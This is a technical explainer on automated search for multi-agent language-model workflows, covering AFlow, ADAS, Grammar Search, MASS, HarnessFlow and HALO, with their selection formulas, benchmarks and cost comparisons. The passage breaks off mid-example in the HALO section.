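# Automated search over multi-agent workflows for reasoning tasks: when task decomposition and delegation help

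## What is a multi-agent workflow, and what does it mean to search for one?

A multi-agent workflow is a program that answers a question by calling a large language model several times, usually with different instructions each time, and feeding the output of one call into the next. One call may draft a plan, two more may attempt a solution, and a fourth may check the work. At first people wrote these programs by hand. Workflow search automates this by proposing workflows, running them on sample questions, scoring the results and keeping the best. Researchers have applied it mostly to problems with checkable answers, such as school and competition mathematics and short programming tasks. It is attractive because a good arrangement of calls might let a cheap model do the work of an expensive one. The main dispute in the field is whether the gains come from the arrangement or only from the extra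 calls.

### Agents, workflows and operators

In this literature, an agent is one language model working under its own prompt, with its own context and possibly with tools such as a code interpreter or web search. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) defines it as a base model, a prompt and a set of tools. This is less demanding than the definition used by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), who survey the wider field and reserve the term for models that plan, act and learn through continual interaction with an environment. Many agents in searched workflows don't meet that stricter definition, because they only receive a prompt and produce one reply. A "team of five" may be five prompts sent to the same model. A workflow is called homogeneous when all its agents run on the same underlying model, and according to *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, most current multi-agent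 systems are homogeneous.

A workflow is then a set of model calls plus the rules that say in what order they run and what each one sees. A word problem makes this concrete. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, give one about a dairy farmer who got 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning, 82 yesterday evening, and 18 fewer this morning than yesterday morning. She has sold all but 24 gallons at $3.50 each. What did she earn? (She got 50 gallons this morning, so 200 in all; she sold 176, for $616.) A small workflow for such problems could plan, solve twice, compare and answer:

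```
                    +--> solver A --+
question --> planner                +--> comparer --> answer
                    +--> solver B --+
```

The same thing as pseudocode:

```
def workflow(question):
    plan = call(model, PLAN, question)
    a = call(model, SOLVE, question, plan)
    b = call(model, SOLVE, question, plan)
    if same_number(a, b):
        return a
    return call(model, COMPARE, question, a, b)
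```

Suppose solver A returns 616, and solver B fails to account for the unsold milk and returns 700. Because the answers differ, the program makes a fourth call, which receives the question and both solutions and picks one. If the solvers had agreed, three calls would have been enough. The drawing does not show that condition, which is one reason many search systems represent workflows as code. Code already has branches and loops, while a plain graph needs extra notation for them. The example also illustrates coupling, the degree to which subtasks depend on one another's results. The farmer's income can't be calculated until the amount she sold is known, so giving each step to a different agent would save no time here.

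An operator is a ready-made building block of a workflow that packages a common pattern, such as "review and revise" or "vote over several answers". *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) supplies seven. Its "test" operator runs a candidate program against test cases and, when one fails, sends the error back to the model for repair. Its "programmer" operator has the model write Python for a mathematics problem and executes the code. There is also a catch-all, "custom", which is one model call with whatever prompt the search produces.

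Most of these systems use two models. The designer model writes or edits candidate workflows during the search, and the executor model runs inside the workflow and answers the questions. Only the executor is needed after the search ends. In the main AFlow experiments, the designer was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the executor was the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini. The designer writes one new candidate per round, for at most 20 rounds, while the executor runs every candidate five times on a set of sample questions, so most of the model calls are to the executor.

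### The search problem

Zhang and colleagues state the problem in a form that later papers largely keep. Let T be a task, S the set of all possible workflows, and G(W, T) the score of workflow W on the task, for instance the share of questions it answers correctly. The search looks for

W* = arg max G(W, T), over all W in S.

Each call inside W has a model, a prompt, a temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's output is) and an output format, and the edges between calls can form any structure that code can express. Other systems add tools to this list. The search objective can also include cost. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* maximises αP − βC, where P is performance, C is the money or tokens spent, and the weights α and β set the trade-off between them.

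It is impossible to try every workflow in S, because there is no limit to the prompts and practically none to the code. Even with fixed prompts and no branching, ten-step chains of the seven AFlow operators give 7^10, or about 282 million, candidates. Running each of them once on 33 sample questions (a fifth of a common programming benchmark) would take more than nine billion runs. A search that tries 20 workflows therefore covers almost none of the space, and its success depends heavily on how good the designer model's proposals are. Zhang and colleagues shrink the space by fixing the model, the temperature and the format, so that the search varies only the prompts, the operators and the code that connects them.

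T can be a whole dataset or a single question, and the choice makes a large difference. Task-level search finds one workflow for the dataset and reuses it on every question, while query-level search makes a new workflow for each question. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) formalize the contrast in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* Task-level search picks the single W with the best average score on a set of validation questions (questions set aside for tuning), while query-level search learns a generator φ that maps each question q to its own workflow, W_q = φ(q). The argument for query-level search is that questions differ, and a one-line sum does not need a planner and two solvers. The drawback is that the design work must be repeated for every question.

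Designing a workflow for each query brought little improvement on four benchmarks. Wang, Xu and colleagues compared the best AFlow workflow with ScoreFlow, a query-level method, and found ScoreFlow ahead by 1.2 to 1.4 points on three of them and behind by 0.3 on the fourth. But the questions within each dataset are fairly uniform, and a single workflow should do best under those conditions. *OOPMAS* (2026) argues for query-level design on the grounds that real streams of questions are mixed and no single workflow handles them all.

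Some systems fall between the two. MaAS, for example, learns one distribution over possible architectures and then draws from it. *RobustFlow* (2025) classes it as task-level, while *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods that generate a workflow for each run. The latter, a survey, sorts systems by when their structure becomes fixed: before deployment, just before a run, or during the run, when a system may add an agent because something has gone wrong.

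A search also needs a source for its scores. The usual one is labelled examples, meaning questions with known answers. The procedure runs each candidate on them and counts. This is objective but expensive: by the estimate of Wang, Xu and colleagues, a full AFlow search consumes between a million and a hundred million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). It is also only as good as the labels. One of the three sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues print has a party of six drinking 9, 8 and 5 cans of soda out of 36. That leaves 14, but the reference solution adds a stray 3 and arrives at 11, so a workflow that reasons correctly loses the point. (They put the share of seriously flawed problems in their dataset below 2 percent.)

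The alternative is to have a model estimate a workflow's score. In SCALE (Wang, Xu and colleagues), the designer model predicts how well a new workflow will score, and the system corrects the prediction with real runs on 1 to 3 percent of the validation questions. The predictions differed from the true scores by 0.16 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and had a correlation of 0.52 with them. That is probably accurate enough to discard bad workflows but not to rank good ones. Final accuracy still fell by only 0.61 percent on average, with up to 83 percent fewer tokens, which makes sense if the leading candidates were nearly equal, as the same experiments suggest. *AdaptFlow* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. It learns a general workflow from scored training questions, then adapts it to groups of new questions using only a description of them, without their answers.

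### From hand-built teams to workflows made per question

The first teams of agents copied human ways of dividing work. CAMEL (2023) paired an agent that gives instructions with one that follows them. MetaGPT (2023) gave its agents roles in a software company, from product manager to engineer. In multi-agent debate, also from 2023, several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. In 2024, ADAS had a language model write whole agent systems as code, and AFlow followed a few months later with a tree search over such programs. Both produce one workflow per dataset. From 2025, research shifted to building a workflow for each question. FlowReasoner trains a model to write that workflow, while HALO has a planning agent split the question into subtasks and role-design agents write instructions for the worker agents that carry them out. OOPMAS (October 2026) uses an off-the-shelf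 model, without training, to write a pool of specialist agents for each question and then the program that coordinates them.

### Self-consistency, the simplest competitor

An obvious alternative to any workflow that makes five calls is to ask one model the same question five times and take the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method, called self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The model reasons step by step each time, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. The method then counts only the final answers and returns the answer a that maximises Σ 1(a_i = a), where a_i is the answer from attempt i and the indicator 1(·) equals one when the two match and zero otherwise.

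Suppose five attempts at the milk problem give 616, 700, 616, 441 and 616. The vote returns 616, which three attempts gave. One of these attempts picked at random would be wrong two times in five.

How much voting helps depends on how often the model is right on a single attempt. If attempts are independent and all wrong attempts give the same answer, a majority vote over five attempts raises accuracy from 60 to 68 percent, or from 80 to 94 percent, but lowers it from 40 to 32 percent. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents this kind of drop for small models on hard science questions. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples only strengthen the wrong majority. In that study, neither the level of agreement among samples nor the model's token-by-token uncertainty, both easy to compute, identified which questions were safe to vote on.

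In 2022, voting over 40 samples per question raised the score of Google's PaLM model from 56.5 to 74.4 percent on the collection of word problems that includes the dairy farmer. Voting helps strong recent models much less. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that on an official practice version of the American law-school admission test, frontier models gave the same answer five times out of five on 92 to 97 percent of questions, and repeated their few errors in every sample. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers and made none wrong. Small models gained 3.9 to 4.9 points on that set, but voting also made many of their right answers wrong. For one of them, it corrected 98 answers and made 58 wrong. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) also found that gains level off early and sometimes reverse at high sample counts.

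Voting also needs answers that software can match, such as a number or a letter. This is a problem for code, since two correct programs rarely look alike. AFlow's "ensemble" operator instead labels the candidate solutions A, B, C and asks a model to name the letter of the best one. This is one more model call with its own chance of error, although it may look like a vote in a diagram.

### The benchmarks

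Most of the evidence comes from a handful of public test sets.

- HumanEval is a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, with 7.7 automatic tests each on average, from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*.
- MBPP holds 974 short Python tasks for entry-level programmers, with three tests each; Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, collected them.
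- GSM8K, the source of the milk and soda problems, contains 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps.
- MATH consists of 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects, graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty and scored by exact match, as *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) describes. Workflow papers often use only a few hundred of the hardest.
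- MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, many of them from practice exams, according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020).
- GPQA Diamond is a small set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that a web search would not give the answer away.
- HLE-Maths is the mathematics portion of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from academic specialists.
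- SWE-bench Lite asks for repairs to real open-source software: the system gets a bug report and the code, and its change must pass the project's tests.
- BrowseComp-Plus poses questions whose answers are hard to find, and supplies a fixed collection of documents to search in place of the live web.

Scores on the older benchmarks have little room to improve. In the comparison by Wang, Xu and colleagues, the best AFlow workflow scored 99.24 percent on HumanEval. With a fifth of the problems set aside for the search, 131 remain for the test, so that score corresponds to missing one problem.

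The usual measure for code is pass@1, the share of problems that a system solves with one submission. It is the k = 1 case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k by drawing n attempts per problem, counting the c correct ones, and averaging 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) over the problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For k = 1 this is c/n. For a workflow, one submission means one final answer, however many drafts came before it. For example, the best MBPP workflow in the AFlow experiments makes one submission per problem, although it writes three programs, has a model choose among them, tests the choice, and attempts a repair if it fails.

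## How do search algorithms find a workflow?

Many workflow searches produce new candidates by editing a workflow that has already scored well. AFlow is the best example to study because later systems reuse several of its steps and Zhang and colleagues published the log of a real search.

### One round of AFlow

AFlow keeps its candidates in a tree. Each node is a complete workflow in Python code, and each branch is one edit to the workflow above it. The root is a blank template that makes a single model call with no special prompt. The designer model can build on this template with seven operators: generate, format, review and revise, ensemble, test, programmer and custom.

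Before the search starts, AFlow randomly splits the dataset into 20 percent for validation and 80 percent for testing. It runs the template five times on the validation questions and keeps the questions whose scores vary most between runs. This saves money by dropping questions that almost any workflow would get right. But it also drops questions that the template gets wrong every time, some of which a better workflow might have solved.

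The search then runs for at most 20 rounds. Each round begins with the choice of a workflow to edit. The eligible ones are the top scorers (three, in the published settings) and the original template, and AFlow draws one of them at random with probability

P(i) = λ · 1/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(s_i − s_max)) / Σ_j exp(α(s_j − s_max)).

Here n is the number of eligible workflows, s_i is the score of workflow i, and s_max is the best score so far. The first term gives every workflow the same chance, and the second favours the high scorers. The setting λ = 0.2 fixes how much weight the equal chances get, while α = 0.4 fixes how steeply the odds fall as the score drops. Suppose three workflows are eligible, with scores of 60, 58 and 50 percent:

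| Score | exp(0.4 × (score − 60)) | Share of the total | Probability of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.61 |
| 58 | 0.449 | 0.306 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.08 |

The weakest workflow still has an 8 percent chance of being selected, nearly all of it from the equal-chance term. Without that term, the search could use its whole budget on a workflow that no small edit improves.

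The example assumes that scores are percentages. Zhang and colleagues don't specify a scale when they define the formula, and the scores in their log are fractions between 0 and 1. With 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50 in the formula, the probabilities would be 0.338, 0.335 and 0.327, so the search would hardly favour good workflows. The formula is therefore useful only with percentages. The paper is also inconsistent about the settings. Its detailed pseudocode has λ = 0.4 and α = 0.2, which would give probabilities of 0.47, 0.36 and 0.18 in the same example.

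Next, the designer model edits the chosen workflow. Its prompt contains the workflow's code, the earlier edits and their effects, and a log of questions the workflow got wrong, with the expected answers. The instructions call for a single modification, such as a new operator or a reworded prompt, and cap the complexity of the result. They also include standard techniques to consider, such as review, revision and voting.

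The error log also lets the designer infer which answer format the grader accepts. In the search on MATH, the second workflow already instructed the executor to put its final answer in a LaTeX box, although nobody had given the designer the scoring rules. In *Multi-Agent Design*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) attribute AFlow's good results in their own comparison to this feedback and the ready-made operators.

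AFlow then runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions and averages the scores. It records the edit, the new workflow's score, and whether that score beat the parent's, and attaches this record to the parent workflow. The designer sees the record if the search returns to the same parent. The search stops early if the best three workflows stay the same for five rounds.

### What a real search looks like

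The log for MATH covers hard competition problems from four subjects. Part of the tree looks like this, with validation scores in percent:

```
1   blank template                               48.7
|-- 2   add programmer operator                  52.4
|   |-- 3   add ensemble operator                52.8
|   |   |-- 5   add detailed solution            55.1  (best)
|   |   |-- 9   add detailed solution            53.8
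|   |   `-- 10  add step-by-step solution        50.4
|   `-- 6   add ensemble operator                47.2
`-- 8   add ensemble, without programmer         43.4
```

The biggest early gain came from the programmer operator, which has the model write and execute Python. In round 8, the search went back to the template, even though at least three better workflows existed by then, and tried an ensemble without code execution, which scored well below the template. The equal-chance term allows the search to return to weaker workflows in this way.

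Every score in the log is a multiple of 1/595, which fits 119 validation questions run five times each. Round 3 counts as a success because it got 314 of 595 answers right and its parent got 312, but a difference of two answers is almost no evidence about which workflow is better.

The designer added an ensemble to the round-2 workflow three times, with nearly the same description each time, and the results were 52.8, 52.4 and 47.2 percent. It also added a detailed solution step to the round-3 workflow three times, in slightly different words, with results of 55.1, 53.8 and 50.4 percent. The code and prompts differed each time, and these details evidently mattered more than the idea. AFlow's memory therefore records that adding an ensemble both helped and hurt. Zhang and colleagues attribute the jump to 55.1 to the clarity of the detailed solutions, but that is hard to reconcile with a nearly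 identical edit that lowered the score.

At least three of the edits scored zero. Since the blank template gets almost half the questions right, the most likely cause is that their code crashed or returned answers in the wrong format.

At 595 runs per candidate, a full 20-round search on this dataset takes about 11,900 workflow runs, most of which involve several model calls. The best workflow appeared in round 5, and no later workflow through round 19 beat it. Because the search keeps the highest of many noisy scores, the selected workflow's validation score will tend to overstate its performance.

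Zhang and colleagues describe AFlow's search as a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, but it is a loose one. In the usual form, used by programs that play Go, a node is a partial sequence of moves, the search walks down from the root, and the result of each trial updates the average value of every node on the path. In AFlow, each node is a finished program with its own measured score. The search picks from a short list of the best nodes, wherever they are in the tree, and a child's score never changes its parent's. The tree mainly records past edits, and the method is roughly hill-climbing with a memory and some random restarts. HALO and HierFlow, two systems built around planning agents, also use tree search.

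### ADAS: an archive in place of a tree

ADAS, the older system, uses an archive of past designs and their scores instead of a tree. Its designer model reads the archive, writes the code for a new design, and adds the result to the archive. The archive starts with common patterns such as self-consistency and debate. Because the designer may write any code, ADAS can in principle reach any workflow that AFlow can.

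The prompt grows with every round, and according to Zhang and colleagues, the designer has to find what matters in a long list of complete programs with only their order and scores to guide it. Zhou and colleagues also found that ADAS kept proposing complicated arrangements without improving the prompts inside them. Both groups were promoting competing systems, but the one ADAS design that Zhang and colleagues print in full supports their criticisms. For questions that require facts from several documents, it uses three "expert" agents, then two rounds in which one agent retrieves knowledge, another verifies it and three more refine the answers, and then a final judge, for a total of 14 model calls per question. The retrieval agent has no knowledge base to search and is just another prompt to the same model.

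Searching over free-form code can also produce invalid programs. *Grammar Search for Multi-Agent Systems* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) found that this happened in more than 20 percent of ADAS's attempts.

### Grammar Search: a fixed set of parts

Singh and colleagues avoid invalid programs by not having the language model write code. They split four well-known designs (step-by-step reasoning, self-consistency, self-refinement and debate) into components by hand. To join the components, they wrote a context-free grammar, which is a set of rewriting rules. The grammar groups components by how many answers they take in and put out. A component that produces five answers must be followed by one that accepts several, such as a debate or a majority vote. A single-answer component may come before a self-critique step. For example, the grammar allows five role-based answers followed by two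 rounds of debate and a vote, but it doesn't allow a vote over one answer.

The search is random sampling with one correction. Pure random sampling rarely reaches components that need several rule applications, so the algorithm counts how often each component has appeared and forces the rare ones into the next samples. It scores each new sequence on about 160 validation problems and keeps the best. The algorithm generates candidates without a designer model, although models still answer the questions.

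This method beat earlier searches on four of five benchmarks in the first version of the paper. Singh and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo tree search on their grammar, and it did no better than forced random sampling. One reason may be that the printed rules allow only 268 different systems of up to four components, so a modest random sample covers a fair part of the space. However, Grammar Search can't produce a prompt or a kind of step that isn't in the grammar.

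### MASS: instructions first

Zhou and colleagues designed MASS on the view that a team of badly instructed agents will perform badly however it is arranged. The system therefore works in three stages, optimizing prompts before topology (the arrangement of agents and the connections between them).

In the first stage, an automatic prompt optimizer improves a single agent. It tries different instructions and picks worked examples from the model's own correct answers. The optimizer then does the same for each building block in its smallest useful form. For debate, that means two agents that answer and one that debates. The other blocks are aggregation of parallel answers, reflection, summarizing and tool use. MASS records the influence of each block,

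I = (validation score of the optimized block) / (validation score of the optimized single agent).

The second stage searches for an arrangement of blocks. For each candidate, MASS randomly chooses which blocks to keep, with probabilities proportional to exp(I/t), where I is a block's influence and t = 0.05. Three blocks with influences of 1.05, 1.00 and 0.95 would have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so a block that scores 5 percent worse than a single agent is rarely kept. MASS then randomly chooses the number of agents and rounds for the remaining blocks, up to 10 agents in total, and connects the blocks in a fixed order: summarize, reflect, debate, aggregate. It tests ten such arrangements three times each on the validation set. The third stage runs the prompt optimizer again on the whole best-scoring arrangement, because an agent's best instructions may depend on what the other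 agents send it.

MASS chooses arrangements by random sampling and uses the language model only to write prompts. Much of the work can therefore run in parallel. MASS can test all ten arrangements at once, while AFlow and ADAS have to score each candidate before they propose the next. The fixed order in MASS also removes many equivalent or pointless candidates, along with any good workflow that needs a different order. Ablations can show how much each stage contributes.

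### Systems that train a designer

AFlow, ADAS, Grammar Search and MASS all end with one workflow per dataset. Other systems use the labelled questions to train something that can produce a workflow for a new question.

MaAS trains a probability distribution over operators arranged in layers. For each question, it samples operators layer by layer, with probabilities that depend on the question, so a hard question can receive more steps than an easy one. Training rewards correct answers and penalizes cost. Papers disagree about whether MaAS is task-level or query-level because it learns the distribution for a whole dataset but samples a workflow for each question.

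MAS-Orchestra (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model, the orchestrator, to write out a whole multi-agent system at once for a given question. The orchestrator treats agents as callable functions. During training, it proposes systems, runs them, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to correct answers. It has no tree or archive when used, because what it has learned is in its weights. ScoreFlow, another trained generator, learns from comparisons between better and worse workflows.

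All such training has a credit problem, because a workflow with six agents gets one score, and a score of zero doesn't identify which agent failed. To address this, FlowRight, the system in *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives separate rewards for output that software can parse, a valid contribution, a workflow that runs to the end, and a correct answer. It also subtracts a penalty for the share of a component's steps that caused a failure. If the component that designs the workflow wrote four steps and one of them was the root cause, its penalty term is −0.25 before weighting.

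FlowRight can also train the agents that run inside the workflow, which most systems leave fixed. With a small open model, training several roles together raised accuracy by 5.03 points over the untrained system, compared with 2.83 points for training one role alone. Part of that gain comes from better agents rather than better workflow design.

*BayesFlow* (2026) needs no trained generator, and it samples a range of workflows instead of searching for the single best one. The probability of sampling a workflow is proportional to its prior, the designer model's initial estimate of how plausible it is, multiplied by exp(R), where R is the workflow's reward from testing.

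### HarnessFlow: searching the whole agent program

*HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended tree search from workflows to harnesses. A harness is the complete program around a model. It controls what the model sees and remembers, which tools it can call and when it stops. For a task such as repairing software, these choices can matter more than the number of agents. A coding agent designs the harnesses. It can open any earlier program in the search, read its execution records and borrow from a library of reusable code. It may change several files at once, whereas AFlow's designer is asked for a single modification.

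Selection also works differently. HarnessFlow shortlists up to five programs and mixes two probabilities for each. One depends on the score, and the other on how many times the search has already edited that program:

P(i) = 0.65 · exp(q_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(q_j/τ) + 0.35 · (1 + d_i)^(−1) / Σ_j (1 + d_j)^(−1).

The score q_i runs from 0 to 1, and d_i is the number of direct edits so far. The temperature τ follows the statistical error of the scores, within fixed limits, so that the search ignores differences that are probably noise. On this scale, the earlier scores are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50. If the search has edited the best program twice and the others never, the probabilities are 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20 with τ = 0.05, which is roughly the error for 100 test cases. AFlow would still give the best program 0.61, since its formula has no term for past edits. HarnessFlow is closer than AFlow to standard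 tree search in this respect.

Each search is limited to 15 attempts and runs every candidate five times on 92 to 105 validation tasks. The best programs averaged 69.48 percent on the test tasks of six benchmarks, 10.89 points above the initial programs. Meta-Harness is a more useful baseline than the initial programs because it also rewrites the full program, with the same coding agent and 15 attempts, but keeps no search tree. HarnessFlow scored 3.95 points higher than Meta-Harness, which is decent evidence that the tree helps, although the component library may account for some of the difference.

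It also seems to conflict with the findings of Singh and colleagues, who got no benefit from tree search. Random sampling already covers a grammar with a few hundred short combinations thoroughly. The space of complete programs is open-ended, so building on earlier successes probably helps more there. Later rounds of HarnessFlow's search also helped. Its best validation score averaged 71.5 percent after three candidates and 74.2 percent after fifteen, and on four of the six benchmarks the eventual winner appeared in round 10 or later.

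### The methods side by side

| System | What it searches | What guides the search | When the cost falls | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Free-form code for agent systems | A designer model that reads an archive of scored designs | Once per dataset, before use | Validation questions with answers |
| AFlow | Code, prompts and operators | Scores, error logs and the record of past edits in a tree | Once per dataset; up to 20 rounds with five runs each | 20 percent of the dataset |
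| MaAS | A distribution over layers of operators | Training on correctness and cost | Mostly in training, with a cheap draw per question | Training questions with answers |
| MASS | Prompts, then the arrangement of blocks, then prompts again | A prompt optimizer and the measured influence of each block | Once per dataset, partly in parallel | Validation questions with answers |
| Grammar Search | Sequences of fixed components | Random sampling that favours rare components | Once per dataset | About 160 questions with answers |
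| MAS-Orchestra | The weights of an orchestrator model | Reinforcement learning | In training, plus one design step per question | Training questions with checkable answers |
| HarnessFlow | The complete agent program | Scores, edit counts and a coding agent that reads past runs | Once per benchmark; 15 attempts with five runs each | 92 to 105 tasks with automatic scoring |

All seven methods need labelled questions or tasks with an automatic check. MaAS and MAS-Orchestra design a workflow for each question, but they still need labels, which they use in a training run instead of a search.

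### Is a new workflow for each question worth its cost?

Searching once per dataset takes many tokens, but they can be spread over every question the workflow answers. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, AFlow used 30.6 million tokens on MATH. That is more than 60,000 tokens per question over the roughly 490 test questions, but it would be about 300 per question over 100,000 questions. A query-level system can spread only its training compute this way.

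Wang and colleagues report both scores and token counts for AFlow and ScoreFlow on six benchmarks. Two of them, DROP and HotpotQA, test reasoning over written passages. Scores are in percent and tokens in millions:

| Benchmark | AFlow score | ScoreFlow score | AFlow tokens | ScoreFlow tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 90.30 | 91.48 | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| HotpotQA | 77.57 | 76.85 | 31.1 | 27.2 |
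| GSM8K | 96.58 | 97.79 | 11.1 | 28.3 |
| MATH | 82.92 | 84.35 | 30.6 | 40.3 |
| HumanEval | 99.24 | 98.91 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| MBPP | 89.74 | 89.63 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

ScoreFlow, the per-question method, scored higher on three benchmarks and lower on the other three. On average it scored 0.44 points higher and used about 29 percent more tokens in total. This is weak evidence for per-question design, but the extra token use isn't enormous, and on HumanEval and HotpotQA ScoreFlow used fewer tokens. The counts leave out the tokens used to run the finished workflows on the test questions. That could matter, because a per-question system would most plausibly save tokens by giving easy questions a short workflow.

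Wang and colleagues also argue against query-level design on the grounds that a small pool of reusable workflows already captures most of the benefit. They took AFlow's five best workflows and counted a question as covered if at least one of them answered it correctly. Coverage was 87.04 percent on MATH and 93.87 percent on DROP, above ScoreFlow's accuracy on both.

This comparison favours the pool, because coverage counts a question as solved if any of five answers is right, while ScoreFlow gives only one. The pool still fell short of ScoreFlow on GSM8K, with 97.35 percent against 97.79. Wang and colleagues also ran AFlow's single best workflow five times to see whether randomness alone would produce the same coverage. It reached 83.39 percent on MATH and 96.87 percent on GSM8K, both below ScoreFlow. So luck across repeated runs doesn't explain ScoreFlow's small lead on the mathematics benchmarks.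 A fairer test would add a selector that picks one workflow from the pool for each question, then compare accuracy and total cost.

SCALE's search used up to 83 percent fewer tokens than AFlow's, the largest saving in the study. Both methods produce one workflow per dataset, so the saving doesn't come from choosing between per-dataset and per-question workflows. The 83 percent saving was on MBPP, where token use fell from 3.92 million to 0.68 million. On HotpotQA, the saving was 54 percent. SCALE saves tokens by running only the first few candidates on the full validation set. After that, it relies on the designer model's predictions and adjusts a prediction toward the measured result only when a few real runs clearly contradict it.

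The designer's uncorrected predictions are close to useless for ranking workflows. Their correlation with the true scores was 0.05, so the model could write a good workflow but could not tell by reading which of its workflows was better. Scores from a handful of real runs had a correlation of 0.68, higher than the 0.52 of the estimate that combined both. But because they came from so few questions, those scores were off by 0.22 on average, against 0.16 for the combination, and such errors distort a search that also contains fully measured candidates. In the final test, the combination beat the small-sample scores on five of the six benchmarks.

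## How do planning agents and role-design agents divide a task?

AFlow and the other dataset-level searches score a workflow by running it on questions with known answers. HALO (May 2025) and HierFlow (July 2026) instead build a workflow for a single question by splitting it into subtasks, and they use a language model's judgement in place of known answers. HALO's planning agent issues one subtask and waits for the result before deciding on the next, whereas HierFlow plans all the subtasks as a graph at the start and changes the graph if the work goes badly.

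### HALO: one subtask at a time

*HALO* (Hou, Tang and Wang, 2025) arranges its agents in three layers, with a planning agent at the top, role-design agents in the middle and worker agents at the bottom. Four agents rewrite the user's question before it reaches these layers.

```
question --> 4 rewriting agents --> planning agent --> role-design agents

^                      |

|                      v
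                                     results <-- judge and <-- worker agents

scorer
```

An invented problem in the style of the MATH benchmark shows what each agent does. How many integers n from 1 to 100 make n² − n divisible by 6? The expression equals n(n − 1), a product of two consecutive integers, so it is always even and we only need to check divisibility by 3. It is divisible by 3 when n leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 3. There are 33 integers with remainder 0 and 34 with remainder 1, so the answer is 67. The agents' outputs below are also invented, but the steps are HALO's.

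The first rewriting agent extracts the type of task (counting), the intent (find how many n qualify) and the key details (the range and the divisor). The second uses these to write a template that states the task, the goal, the limits on the input and the output format. The third adds advice on how to reason and instructions for using tools, and the fourth writes the final prompt. HALO therefore makes four model calls before it attempts any mathematics. Each rewrite can also lose a condition. The later agents receive the rewritten prompt and the extracted details but not the original question, so if "from 1 to 100" became "below 100" in both, they would all solve the wrong problem and get 66.

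The planning agent then issues the first subtask. In general it produces

T_k = plan(Q*, F, H_{k−1}),

where T_k is subtask number k, Q* is the rewritten prompt, F holds the extracted type, intent and details, and H_{k−1} is the record of earlier subtasks and their results. At the start this record is empty. A sensible first subtask would be "find which remainders on division by 3 make n(n − 1) divisible by 6".

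Role-design agents read the subtask and create workers for it. Here they might create a number theorist who reasons about remainders and a checker who tries small values of n. They write each worker a system prompt, which contains standing instructions for the model. HALO creates new roles for every subtask, unlike MetaGPT, which uses a fixed set.

In Hou and colleagues' formulas, neither the role-design agents nor the workers receive the record of earlier results, so they see those results only if the planning agent copies them into the text of the next subtask. The second subtask therefore has to state the condition already found, as in "count the integers from 1 to 100 that leave remainder 0 or 1 on division by 3". If the planner wrote only "count the qualifying integers", the workers would have to derive the condition again and might get a different one. How well the planner writes the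 subtasks matters more when they depend more on one another.

### How HALO chooses the next worker

Within a subtask, HALO uses Monte Carlo tree search to decide which worker acts next. Each node of the tree is a worker, and a path through the tree is one way to carry out the subtask. The search starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the worker with the highest value of

UCT(i) = v_i / n_i + α √(ln N / n_i).

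Here v_i is the worker's score, n_i is the number of times the search has visited it, and N is the number of visits to its parent. The first term favours workers with good results, and the second, weighted by α, favours workers the search has rarely tried. UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees) is the usual selection rule in this kind of search.

The search then adds a new worker below the selected one and uses further workers to simulate the rest of the subtask. A judging agent labels each output "success", "fail" or "continue", and a scoring agent rates it from 0 to 1. In the example, "remainders 0 and 1" might receive "success" and 0.9, while "n must be a multiple of 3", which misses half the cases, might receive "continue" and 0.5. A language model produces both the label and the score, so its errors directly affect the search.

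Finally, HALO updates the score of every worker on the path:

new v_i = (v_i · n_i + λ + sum of the children's scores) / (n_i + number of children).

The children are the simulated workers directly below worker i, and λ is a bonus or penalty that depends on the judge's label for the simulation's last output. Hou and colleagues don't give values for λ or α, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a worker has a score of 0.60 after two visits. The simulation adds two children with scores of 0.7 and 0.9 and ends in success, so λ = 0.2. The worker's new score is (0.60 × 2 + 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.9) / (2 + 2) = 0.75.

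If the simulation had ended in failure with λ = −0.2, the new score would be 0.65. The worker's score would rise despite the failure because the scoring agent rated the intermediate steps highly. With λ = −1, the score would drop to 0.45. The size of λ therefore determines whether the judge's verdict outweighs the scorer's ratings, but a reader who wants to reproduce the system has to guess it.

There is also a problem with how the two formulas fit together. The update already produces an average, but the selection rule divides it by the number of visits again. HALO's update follows Pan, Deng and Huang (2025), in *CoAT*, an earlier tree search over reasoning steps, and their selection rule uses the averaged score without dividing it. The difference can change which worker the search picks. Take the worker above, now with a score of 0.75 and four visits, and a rival with a score of 0.40 and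 one visit. Let N = 5 and α = 0.3:

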